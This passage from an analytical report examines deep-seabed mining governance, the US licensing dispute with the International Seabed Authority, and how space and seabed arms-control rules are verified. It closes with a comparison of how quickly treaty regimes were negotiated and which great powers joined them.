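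The Agreement brought in nearly every other leading power. Germany joined in 1994, Japan, France and China in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. The United States signed the Agreement in July 1994 and was a provisional member of the Authority, with a seat on the Council, until that status expired in November 1998.

### Why the Senate has not approved it

President Clinton sent the convention and the Agreement to the Senate in October 1994. Jesse Helms, who became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee the following January, would not hold hearings on them. Under later chairmen the committee approved the treaty by 19 votes to none in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007, but the full Senate never took it up. In 2012, 34 Republican senators said they would vote no. That was just enough to defeat the treaty, because approval requires two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote.

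Opponents argue that joining would subject American companies to an international body and send royalties through it to other governments, including some hostile ones. They also say the United States already has the treaty's navigation rights under customary law. Supporters, who have included the Navy, the oil industry and presidents of both parties, answer that customary law can change and that only members can sponsor companies for contracts that other countries will recognise.

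The 1994 changes met the objections Reagan had listed, so the terms of mining can't be the main reason the United States is still outside the regime. More likely, it has stayed out because the Senate's two-thirds rule lets a committed minority block a treaty few voters care about, and because staying out had few disadvantages while nobody was mining. But opponents have objected since 1982 to an international body having power over resources, and better terms could not remove that objection.

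### An authority with no mines to regulate

The International Seabed Authority, based in Kingston, Jamaica, has a mandate to "organize, regulate, and control" all mineral activity in the Area for humankind as a whole, as quoted in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). It is an autonomous organisation, linked to the UN by agreement, and had 171 member states plus the European Union in August 2026, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026).

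All the members sit in its Assembly, which elects the Council and approves its rules. A Legal and Technical Commission of experts reviews applications, and a Finance Committee handles the money. If the Commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. Two of the four states in a small chamber can therefore prevent the rejection of a plan that everyone else opposes. The Enterprise still has no operations of its own.

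The convention defines the seabed's legal status as common heritage more precisely than the Outer Space Treaty defines the Moon's status. Article 137 vests all rights to the Area's minerals in mankind as a whole, with the Authority acting on its behalf. Nobody may acquire those minerals except under the convention's rules, and its parties may not recognise any other claim. The Moon Agreement had left a comparable system for later negotiation.

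So far the Authority has granted only rights to explore. It has adopted exploration rules for nodules and two other kinds of deposit, and has issued 31 contracts since 2001, five of them to Chinese contractors. Each contractor must have a member state as its sponsor and reports to the Authority every year. Seventeen of the contracts cover parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026) cites an estimate that the zone holds more nickel, cobalt and manganese than all known deposits on land. Many of the early contracts have run past their original 15 years, and the Authority's Council has decided on extension requests from the Chinese contractor COMRA and the Japanese contractor DORD (International Seabed Authority, 2026).

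Nobody has a contract to mine, because the Authority still lacks the mining code, the rules under which it could grant one. The revenue that Pardo expected by 1975 has not arrived.

### The two-year deadline

The 1994 Agreement contains a clause meant to stop the Council from delaying the mining rules forever. If a member state announces that a company it sponsors intends to apply to mine, the Council has two years to finish the rules. If it misses the deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" an application under whatever norms exist.

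Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, invoked the clause in June 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a code. Governments disagree about whether "consider and provisionally approve" obliges the Council to approve an application, but the question has not been tested. No company had applied to the Authority for a mining contract by October 2026, according to Mongabay's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026).

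The deadline had little force partly because the Council can adopt mining rules only by consensus, so any one of its 36 members can hold up the code, regardless of the majority view in each chamber. Opposition to mining has also grown as scientists have learned more about life on the seabed. The Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against mining, counts more than 40 governments that support a moratorium, including Britain, Brazil and Mexico, in *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

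The Council finished a line-by-line reading of the draft's 107 regulations in July 2025, according to *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure* (Bottollier-Depois, 2025). Delegates ended their March 2026 meeting without settling benefit-sharing, liability or compensation for environmental damage, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026). A year after the reading, they made progress on test mining, regional environmental plans and rules against monopolies, according to IISD's *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules*.

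The Council did not adopt the code at its July 2026 meeting. On the last evening, 24 July, it agreed on a plan for continuing the work and invited written proposals by 1 October (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). The secretary-general had hoped for a draft by the end of 2026, but the talks will continue into 2027.

Some delegations also wanted the Authority to set up its Economic Planning Commission before it considered any mining plan, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). The commission would study how seabed mining would harm developing countries that mine the same metals on land. The 1994 Agreement replaced the production ceiling, which would have protected those countries, with a promise of economic assistance.

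### American licences for the international seabed

Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, while the conference was still under way. The act lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American citizens and companies to explore for nodules and mine them beyond national jurisdiction. Congress meant it to last only until a treaty was in force for the United States. The act also taxed future mining to build a fund that the United States might share with other countries under that treaty. The tax lapsed in 1990 without raising any money, because there was no mining to tax.

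NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, all in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The defence company Lockheed Martin now holds the two that survive, which run until June 2027. Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and other Western countries passed similar laws at the time and agreed among themselves to avoid overlapping claims. Those countries have since joined the convention, so the United States is now the only government known to accept applications for the international seabed outside the Authority.

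On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up its licensing, citing the need for mineral supplies that foreign adversaries do not control. Within days The Metals Company, which had spent years pressing the Authority to finish its code, turned to the US government instead. In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for exploration and mining in one application. Previously they needed an exploration licence before they could apply to mine.

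NOAA has received more than ten applications since the order. By 18 November 2026 it had found those of five companies "fully compliant", meaning that they contained the required information:

| Company | Applying for | Area |
|---|---|---|
| The Metals Company USA | Exploration and mining | Clarion-Clipperton Zone, overlapping contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga |
| The Metals Company USA | Exploration | Clarion-Clipperton Zone |
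| American Metal Resources | Exploration | Clarion-Clipperton Zone, overlapping sites the Authority has reserved |
| SeaX | Exploration | Clarion-Clipperton Zone, overlapping sites the Authority has reserved |
| American Deep Sea Minerals | Exploration | Penrhyn Basin, near the Cook Islands |
| Eco Minerals | Exploration | Eight areas in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone and one between Guam and Wake Island |

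NOAA's August 2026 notice, *Deep Seabed Mining*, says the combined application replaced an exploration application that the Congressional Research Service counts separately.

None of these companies has a licence yet. After finding an application compliant, NOAA must certify it, assess the environmental effects and then decide whether to issue a licence. It certified The Metals Company's separate exploration application in May 2026 and announced an environmental study in August. The proposed area covers 122,000 square kilometres and would be the first new exploration area licensed since 1984, according to Harvard EELP's *Deep Sea Mining* (2026). Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had certified the application without showing the public the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting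 of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

NOAA has never issued a mining permit. The Metals Company said on 9 November that it expected a decision on its combined application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

The leases that the United States sold near American Samoa on 19 November 2026 cover seabed in American waters, where the United States, like any coastal state, controls the minerals, so they involve neither the Area nor the Authority. Wetstone U.S. Ventures bought the two leases for $3 million each (Wieffering, 2026, *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa in first sale*). The company needs further approval before it can mine, and three lawsuits are challenging the sale under American law.

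### Is unilateral mining legal?

The United States argues that a treaty does not bind a state that never consented to it, so the Authority regulates mining only "for countries that are parties" to the convention, as NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* puts it. On this view, other countries keep the freedom of the high seas, which American governments have long taken to include collecting nodules, much as it includes fishing. The 1980 act disclaims American sovereignty over the seabed and ownership of it, and the United States says it is regulating its own citizens. It argues similarly that taking minerals from the Moon is different from claiming the Moon.

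Other governments and many lawyers reply that the common heritage principle has become customary law and therefore binds non-parties. The convention has more than 170 parties, and no country other than the United States licenses mining outside it. The United States voted for the 1970 Declaration, which rejected any rights to the seabed incompatible with the future regime. It also signed the 1994 Agreement, taking on a signatory's duty not to defeat its purpose.

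The United States answers the claim that the seabed rules are customary law by arguing that a state is not bound by a rule it has objected to from the beginning. It objected to the moratorium in 1969 and to the mining system in 1982, but its record is mixed, given its vote in 1970 and its years as a provisional member. The objection is stronger against the Authority's power to license than against the principle that nobody may own the seabed. No court has ruled on either point. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) describes the act as valid domestic law with disputed standing under international law.

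Even under the act, NOAA must make findings on the freedom of the high seas and on the country's international obligations before granting a licence, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *DSHMRA 101* (2026). NOAA also acknowledged in 2017 that a company's rights under American law "are not secured internationally". A permit would protect The Metals Company from American competitors, but it would not stop the Authority from granting the same area to someone else. The convention's parties would also have to refuse to recognise the company's title to the nodules, which could make them hard to process or sell abroad.

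The Authority has more power over the company's other subsidiaries. NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, hold exploration contracts with the Authority for some of the same seabed that their American sister company wants to mine. In July 2025 the Authority opened an inquiry into whether the two were still meeting their obligations. In June 2026 they challenged the inquiry as unfair before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. These were the first cases of their kind before the tribunal's seabed chamber, which issued temporary orders on 18 July without deciding who was right, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). Both companies still held their contracts in November.

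Mathlouthi (2026) examines which pollution rules would apply to American mining, leaving aside who owns the nodules. The paper argues that the duties to prevent harm and to assess it beforehand are customary law, and so bind the United States whether or not it accepts the common heritage principle. These duties matter in practice because seabed machines stir up sediment, which can drift from an American licence area into one that the Authority has leased or protected. The Authority's Council could ask the tribunal for an advisory opinion on those duties without American consent.

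## How are the space and seabed rules checked without an international inspectorate?

Governments mostly check on each other. No international body inspects satellites or the ocean floor the way the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. States rely on their own sensors, on what other states choose to report, and on rules that hold governments responsible for their companies. This works fairly well for things visible from a distance, such as a launch or a mining ship, but it cannot show what is inside a satellite. That is now a pressing problem because Western intelligence services reportedly believe Russia is about to put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

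### Visits on the Moon, but not in orbit

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens all stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of the other parties. Visitors must give reasonable notice so that both sides can prepare for a safe visit. Access is reciprocal, so a state that closes its own base can't expect to enter anyone else's.

No state has used its right under Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty to visit another state's stations on the Moon. Only Americans have walked there, and the closest they came to an inspection was in 1969, when the Apollo 12 astronauts visited an earlier American probe. The right will matter once rival countries have stations on the Moon.

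The Outer Space Treaty's inspection right does not apply to satellites, even though Earth orbit is the most likely place for a forbidden weapon. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) traces this gap to an American decision in 1962. President Kennedy had asked a secret committee of diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers whether to support a ban on nuclear weapons in space. Defence officials feared that foreign inspectors would learn too much about American spy satellites. The committee also concluded that inspectors might find a warhead before launch but that the United States could not detect one already in orbit, and it unanimously opposed a ban.

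Kennedy overruled the committee. He questioned whether the United States had to insist on inspection for every subject, and asked how well its own sensors could detect weapons in space. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat privately told an American official that Moscow was "very wary" of inspection. The American replied that Washington would not insist on it, and the Soviet foreign minister soon publicly proposed a ban. The Assembly passed its resolution against orbital weapons the next month. Neither government wanted inspectors near its satellites, so a treaty requiring inspection would probably have failed.

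### What states have to report

Under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, a state must consult other states before any space activity that it has reason to believe could harmfully interfere with theirs. Other states can also request consultations, but the state planning the activity doesn't have to show them anything or change its plans. In January 2007, China consulted no other state before destroying one of its own satellites with a missile, which scattered thousands of pieces of debris.

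States also promise to tell the UN and the public about their space activities as far as they find practicable. *Building trust in space through greater transparency* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, used a UN consultation in Vienna to propose ways to strengthen this practice.

The Registration Convention of 1975 is more specific. It requires each launching state to keep a national register and send the UN an entry for every object it puts into orbit. Each entry gives the launching state, a name or number, the date and place of launch, the basic shape of the orbit and the object's "general function". The deadline is only "as soon as practicable", which can mean months after launch. Reporting later changes of orbit is optional.

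Compliance with the registration rules is fairly good. UNOOSA, which keeps the UN register, has reported that nearly nine in ten spacecraft are registered. But the entries are often too vague to help with arms control. Russia, for example, describes many of its military satellites only as carrying out assignments for its defence ministry. The UN does not check whether such descriptions are true.

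### What national technical means can see

States use their own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means, to monitor each other's compliance. Ground radars and telescopes track objects in orbit, and infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch. Starting in 1963, the United States launched 12 Vela satellites to watch for nuclear explosions that would break the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

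These systems can detect a nuclear explosion in space, but not a bomb stored inside a satellite. A warhead could stay hidden in an ordinary-looking satellite for decades, according to Live Science's *US military confirms weapons in orbit*.

Only a handful of countries have advanced tracking systems (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space*, 2026), so most of the treaty's parties depend on other governments or on companies for tracking data. A government with secret evidence of a breach may not want to publish it, because that could reveal how it got the evidence, and other countries then have to decide whom to believe without seeing it.

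### Why governments supervise private companies

The Liability Convention of 1972 gives states a financial reason to supervise the companies that the Outer Space Treaty makes them responsible for. If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay even if nobody was at fault. For damage in orbit, it must pay only if it, or people it is responsible for, were at fault.

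Under the convention, a "launching state" is any state that launches an object, pays another to launch it, or provides the territory or launch site. If several states qualify, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them, so a government can end up paying for damage caused by a foreign company's satellite launched from its soil. This gives governments a reason to license launches and require insurance. American law, for instance, requires launch companies to carry up to $500 million of insurance against claims by outsiders.

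Liability gives states less reason to prevent collisions in orbit, where fault is hard to prove. In February 2009 a dead Russian satellite hit a working satellite owned by the American company Iridium, and neither government appears to have filed a claim.

If two states can't settle a claim within a year, either can call for a three-member commission. But its decision binds them only if they have agreed to be bound, and no claim has ever reached such a commission.

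### Cosmos 954

The convention's main test came on 24 January 1978, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada with a nuclear reactor on board. A page by the Japanese space agency JAXA, *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), contains Canada's full statement of claim. Debris fell on the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally so.

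The Soviet Union told the UN about the satellite two months after launching it, but did not warn Canada that the satellite was about to fall. On the day it fell, the Soviet ambassador said there should be no sizeable hazard and offered to send specialists. Canada instead wanted immediate answers about the reactor, and got only partial ones in March and May.

The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost Canada almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, without interest. *After the Fall*, an analysis of the claim, explains that this covered only the extra costs of the operation, not what Canada would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway.

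The two governments held three rounds of talks in 1980. On 2 April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a little over a fifth of the total cost. It did not expressly admit liability in the settlement.

This case was unusually easy to prove because the Soviet Union admitted that the satellite was its own and Canada did not have to show negligence. Even so, payment took more than three years to arrange. The prospect of paying also did not persuade the Soviet Union to give up such satellites. It resumed launching them in 1980 with a modified design, and the reactor core of another fell into the South Atlantic in 1983.

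### The alleged Russian weapon

A Russian satellite now poses the most serious challenge yet to the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Russia launched Kosmos 2553 in February 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 km up and said it was for surveillance and remote sensing. American officials suspect that Russia is using it to test parts of a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Late in 2024, commercial radar operators could tell that the satellite was tumbling, but they couldn't determine what it carried.

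Such a weapon would destroy satellites mainly through radiation. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 km above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The test damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to Porteous. About 15,800 working satellites orbit the Earth today.

In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Their draft resolution also called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in space and to accept the need to verify compliance (Arab News, *Russia vetoes a UN resolution*, 2024). Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. The next month a Russian draft on preventing an arms race in space received seven votes for and seven against, with one abstention (UN News, *Second draft resolution on weapons-free outer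 space fails in Security Council*).

The veto shows that a state under suspicion can block even a general statement in favour of verification. It doesn't prove that Russia is building the weapon, since Russia had also argued for a wider ban on all weapons in space.

The allegation became more urgent in November 2026. The US Defense Intelligence Agency again reported that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). On 23 November, German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch such a satellite, Sputnik-S, by the end of the year. It has supposedly been in storage near Moscow for several years, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) describes it as a working version of Kosmos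 2553.

Russia denies all this and says it strictly follows the treaty. German agencies would neither confirm nor deny the reports (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear weapons, told Cole (2026, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*) that he did not think there was evidence of Russia "putting anything nuclear in orbit".

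Outsiders cannot settle the question, and the treaty's wording makes checking harder. Article IV bans placing a nuclear weapon in orbit but not building one on Earth, so if the reports are accurate, Russia has probably not broken it yet. Russia would break it at launch, when inspectors could no longer reach the warhead.

### Could an inspector satellite find a warhead?

It might be possible to inspect a satellite in orbit from another satellite. Danagoulian (2025), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, proposes a small detector that would look for a thermonuclear weapon in the same orbit as Kosmos 2553. That orbit passes through a belt where the Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons. When these hit the weapon's heavy uranium casing, they knock out neutrons. For a proton with an energy of E billion electronvolts, and at least 0.2 billion, the approximate yield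 is:

neutrons per proton = 50 × (E − 0.12)

A proton at 1 billion electronvolts would therefore release about 44 neutrons. These would be hard to tell apart from neutrons from the atmosphere or the inspecting satellite itself. The detector has two layers, which make it possible to work out the direction of a neutron that strikes both. The inspecting satellite would fly beneath the suspect one when the proton flow was strongest. Neutrons from a weapon would then come from above, and those from the atmosphere from below.

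If the neutrons spread out evenly, only about one in two billion would reach a detector 30 cm square and 4 km away, which would register just 0.54% of those arriving from the right direction. Danagoulian calculates that the detector could still identify the weapon in about a week. At half the distance, four times as many neutrons would reach it.

These results come from computer simulations, and nobody has flown the detector. The method also needs an orbit with plenty of fast protons, which many lower orbits lack. The suspect satellite's owner might move the satellite or treat the inspector as an attacker. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, officials and experts who met in Geneva in May 2026 raised the same danger of escalation. Many thought verification would be most useful as a deterrent, because a state that expects to be caught may not launch.

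An inspection before launch would be simpler, but it needs the launching state's permission. Cotterell (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*, suggests that the United States, China and Russia discuss the options in their recently agreed talks on nuclear risk.

### Nuclear weapons on the seabed

The 1971 Seabed Treaty has a fuller procedure for handling suspected violations than the Outer Space Treaty does. It bans nuclear weapons, and installations designed for them, on the seabed more than 12 nautical miles from the coast, but submarines may still carry nuclear weapons.

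Any party may observe another's activities on the seabed beyond this limit, as long as it does not interfere with them. If the observing party still has reasonable doubts, the two governments must consult. If the doubts persist, the observing party notifies the other parties, and they cooperate on further checks, which can include inspecting the object if they agree on how. As a last resort, a party can refer the matter to the Security Council.

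The Soviet Union originally proposed opening seabed installations to visits, much as on the Moon. The United States objected that the comparison did not work because states already had many activities and legal claims on the seabed. Other governments worried that only the great powers could search the deep ocean. The treaty therefore lets a party ask another party for help or use UN procedures, but creates no inspectors of its own.

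No party appears to have used the formal complaints procedure. This is weak evidence of compliance, because few states could find an installation hidden several kilometres underwater. But a fixed weapon there would have had little military value for a country that could put missiles on moving submarines.

### Mining contractors and their sponsors

The International Seabed Authority has more power over mining companies than any UN body has over satellite operators. The law of the sea convention allows it to inspect installations in the Area (the seabed beyond national jurisdiction), and exploration contracts require companies to let its inspectors on board. But it has no standing inspectorate and relies mainly on contractors' reports.

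Contractors send the International Seabed Authority annual reports on their exploration, environmental studies and spending. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission reviews these reports, and every five years the Authority and the contractor review the whole programme. The Authority can fine a contractor for violations, and it can suspend or end the contract if the violations are serious and persistent. But the contractor collects most of the data, so a careless or dishonest company may be hard to catch.

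The sponsoring state provides a second check. Nauru wanted to know how much it could owe if a company it sponsored caused damage, which led the Authority's Council to ask the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an advisory opinion. In February 2011 the judges answered that a sponsor must exercise due diligence, meaning it must make its best efforts to ensure that the company follows the rules but does not have to guarantee that it will.

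Due diligence includes passing suitable laws and enforcing them, so a contract with the company is not enough. The sponsor must also take a precautionary approach and make sure the company assesses its environmental impact. The judges applied the same general standard to rich and poor countries to keep companies from seeking out lenient sponsors. Tonga passed a seabed minerals law in 2014 and Nauru in 2015.

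A sponsor is liable only if it fails in these duties and the failure leads to damage. It therefore has less reason to worry about accidents than a launching state, which pays for damage on the ground however careful it was. If a company cannot pay for all the damage it causes and its sponsor was diligent, there may be no one liable for the rest. The judges suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to cover such losses.

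The standard is also demanding for a small government. Nauru has to supervise a company with a Canadian parent working several kilometres deep in the Pacific, far from Nauru's own waters.

### Did the rules hold because breaches were visible or unattractive?

One explanation for the record so far is that states kept these rules because others would have seen a breach, or because they had little to gain from one. The two parts of this explanation don't fit the evidence equally well:

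| Rule | Could others see a breach? | Reason to break it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons in orbit | They could see the launch but not the payload | Weak at first, stronger as armed forces came to rely on satellites | No known breach |
| No nuclear weapons on the seabed | Only with difficulty | Weak, because submarines are more useful | No known breach |
| Register spacecraft | Yes, from tracking data | Secrecy or convenience | Roughly one in ten missing |
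| Consult before risky activities in space | Yes, afterwards | Secrecy | China did not consult in 2007 |
| Mine the Area only under contract | Yes, at the surface | Weak until mining pays | No commercial mining yet |

States have neglected registration and consultation even when others could see it, so visibility alone evidently doesn't secure compliance. The two nuclear bans have no known breaches, although a breach of either would be much harder to see.

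A lack of incentive explains more of states' restraint. France never joined the seabed arms treaty, and China did not join the Outer Space Treaty until the end of 1983. Neither is known to have placed the forbidden weapons while it was free to do so. From the late 1960s until 1983, the Soviet Union did deploy a missile that could enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit. The United States accepted this system as legal.

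Incentives can change, however. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), a study of Russian thinking about low Earth orbit, finds that Russia sees destroying American satellites as part of its plans for nuclear war. A Russian launch of Sputnik-S would fit the view that states kept the ban only while they had little use for such weapons.

Better evidence against this view would be a state that wanted a forbidden weapon, expected to hide it, and gave it up because of the treaty. Government archives might reveal such a case. They might also reveal a weapon that nobody had noticed, as defectors revealed the Soviet biological programme, which would mean the rule had not held.

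## What explains the differences in speed and in great-power participation?

Governments agreed fastest when only a few of them drafted the text and the leading powers' companies had nothing to pay. Whether those powers joined depended mostly on what they expected to give up by joining. The table counts years from the first proposal of each regime's central idea. "Leading powers" refers only to the states that held most of the technology during the talks.

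| Regime and first proposal | Years to agreed text | Years to entry into force | Years until all leading powers joined | Years to working verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic control under the 1946 commission (November 1945) | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| IAEA (December 1953) | 2.9 | 3.6 | Under 4 | About 8 for single reactors, 18 for whole countries |
| Outer space (September 1960) | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 | No institution inspects |
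| Seabed mining (November 1967) | 14.5, or 26.7 to the revised text | 27.0 | Not yet | About 33 (contractors' own reports) |

The IAEA was the fastest on this count, but the ranking depends on the starting date. If the failed commission was the first round of the same negotiation, atomic energy took almost eleven years to reach an agreed text, longer than the space treaty. The space treaty was also the fastest if the count starts with a full draft, since its negotiators needed less than six months from that point. Britain gave the Americans a first draft of the IAEA Statute in December 1954, according to Fischer, and the conference approved the final version 22 months later. The seabed conference sat for more than eight years.

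The seabed regime is slow on nearly every measure, with a few exceptions. It came into force less than four months after the General Assembly adopted the revised terms. China joined it about 29 years after Malta's proposal, compared with 30 years for the IAEA, whose Board recognised Taiwan's government as China's until 1971.

The order changes again when verification is included. Only the IAEA has inspectors who routinely check what states declare, and they made their first visit five years after the Statute entered into force. The space treaty was quick partly because it did not set up routine inspections.

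### A check from the high seas

Three regimes are a small sample, and all date from the Cold War or its immediate aftermath. The High Seas Treaty of 2023, which protects marine life beyond national jurisdiction, is a useful later case for checking conclusions drawn from them. Like the seabed regime, it belongs to the law of the sea convention and began in the General Assembly.

According to the United Nations, the Assembly set up a working group on the subject in November 2004, and the group held nine sessions between 2006 and 2015. In 2011 it settled on a package of four topics: genetic material from the sea and who profits from it, protected areas, environmental impact assessments, and helping poorer countries gain skills and technology. In June 2015 the Assembly decided to develop a treaty. A preparatory committee met four times, and a conference of governments opened in 2018.

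The text took more than eighteen years if counted from 2004, longer than the 1982 convention. But Ackerson, in *Governing the Unowned Ocean*, counts only "over five years of negotiations", because governments spent more than ten years deciding whether to have a treaty at all. The conference met six times for about two weeks each, with a gap of two and a half years during the pandemic. Its president finished the last articles in March 2023 after more than 36 hours of closed talks, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 19–20 June 2023* (2023). Once governments had agreed on what they were writing, a conference open to all of them wrote the treaty in about twelve weeks of formal sessions.

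The conference adopted the text by consensus on 19 June 2023. Russia called it unacceptable and dissociated itself from the decision, but did not demand a vote, out of respect for the developing countries that wanted the treaty. The treaty entered into force on 17 January 2026 and had 100 parties by September, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). Entry into force took two years and seven months, compared with twelve years for the convention.

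The major powers are split. The Dutch government's treaty database lists France, Japan, China and Britain as parties (Verdragenbank, *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*). The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified, and Russia has not signed. The parties will hold their first conference in New York in January 2027 (Walters, 2026, *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas*).

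### Six explanations for speed

| | 1946 plan | IAEA | Space treaty | Seabed mining | High Seas Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters | 12, in two camps | 8, then 12 | 28, working from two drafts | About 160 | Open to all governments |
| Rough parity between rivals | No | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Earlier declaration of principles | No | No | 1963 | 1970 | Only a list of topics, 2011 |
| Immediate cost to leading powers | High | Low | Low | High in 1982, low in 1994 | Low at first |
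| Money to divide | Little | Aid to hand out | None | A great deal expected | Some |
| Size of package | Weapons and industry together | One agency | Basic principles | Nearly all uses of the sea | Four topics |
| Years to text | Never | 2.9 | 6.2 | 14.5 | 18.6 |

The seabed offers the best comparison, because governments negotiated three agreements about it. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the seabed arms treaty, which opened for signature a little over three years after Malta raised the subject. About 160 states took more than fourteen years to produce the Law of the Sea Convention. A few dozen governments then rewrote its mining chapter in four years. In both quick negotiations, few governments did the drafting and nobody expected revenue soon, so we can't tell from the seabed cases which factor mattered more.

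The High Seas Treaty helps to separate the effect of money from the effect of the number of governments. As many governments could take part in drafting it as in drafting the Law of the Sea Convention, but much less money was at stake, and its conference took about half as long. When delegates suspended their session in August 2022, they had still not settled several points, including how to share money from genetic material and who would own the patents. This suggests that money caused more of the delay than the number of governments did. However, the convention also covered far more subjects, which may explain part of the difference.

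Who provides the money also affects whether great powers join. The IAEA's founders could offer reactors, fuel and training, which made other governments keener to join, and the leading powers chose what to give. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention would have required those powers' companies to pay and their governments to help finance a competitor.

A small drafting group can speed up an agreement its members already want, but it is not enough by itself. The 1946 commission had only twelve members and two serious plans, and it failed because the governments that proposed those plans wanted incompatible things.

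Rough parity between rivals fits the contrast between 1946, when only one side had the bomb, and 1966, when both sides were racing to the Moon. It fits the IAEA badly, because the United States had more than twenty times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1952, and the two still agreed on an agency a few years later. The IAEA Statute did not restrict either arsenal, so the gap between them hardly mattered. Parity probably matters only when a treaty would freeze or remove one side's lead.

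Declaring principles first did not consistently speed up negotiations either. The Outer Space Treaty followed its declaration by three years, but the Law of the Sea Convention followed the seabed declaration by more than eleven, and the High Seas Treaty came twelve years after its list of topics. The IAEA had no declaration of principles and was the quickest of all. The 1963 space declaration saved time because the two governments it would restrain agreed on what most of it meant, whereas in 1970 governments voted for the words "common heritage" while disagreeing about what they required.

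Low initial demands are a better guide to which states join than to how long the talks last. Since it is easy to judge the demands low once a state has joined, a fairer test is what each text required in its first few years. Both plans of 1946 required a large concession from one side at the outset, while the IAEA Statute required little more from members than a share of the administrative budget. The explanation holds up well on this test, with two exceptions. The Moon Agreement placed no immediate burden on states that joined, but the main launching states stayed out, presumably because of what it might require later. The United States is also still outside the seabed regime, although the 1994 Agreement removed most of the early burdens.

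Treaties that cover many subjects take a long time to negotiate, as the law of the sea convention did. The space negotiators saved time by leaving rescue and liability for later. But without the convention's trade-offs between subjects, governments might have produced several quick treaties and no seabed regime. Broad treaties also tend to be negotiated at large conferences, so it is hard to attribute the delay to the number of subjects alone.

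### Eight ways to win over a leading power

Negotiators used eight methods to get buy-in, usually several at once:

| Method | Where they used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | Space treaty, seabed arms treaty, IAEA from 1955 | Both superpowers joined, but the United States also helped write the 1982 convention |
| Consensus | Space committee, seabed conference until 1982, High Seas Treaty | Kept the powers in the talks, but did not secure ratification |
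| Reserved seats | IAEA Board, Seabed Authority's Council | Worked for the IAEA, while the United States has not claimed its seabed seat |
| Exemption of their own programmes | IAEA, Non-Proliferation Treaty | All the nuclear-weapon states joined, though France and China joined the treaty only in 1992 |
| Benefits for joiners | IAEA | Mainly attracted states with less technology |
| Protection of existing investments | Seabed mining, High Seas Treaty | Helped with several powers, but not the United States |
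| Renegotiation after adoption | 1994 Agreement | Brought in nearly every power except the United States |
| Going ahead without a holdout | IAEA in 1954, seabed in 1982, High Seas Treaty | Mixed |

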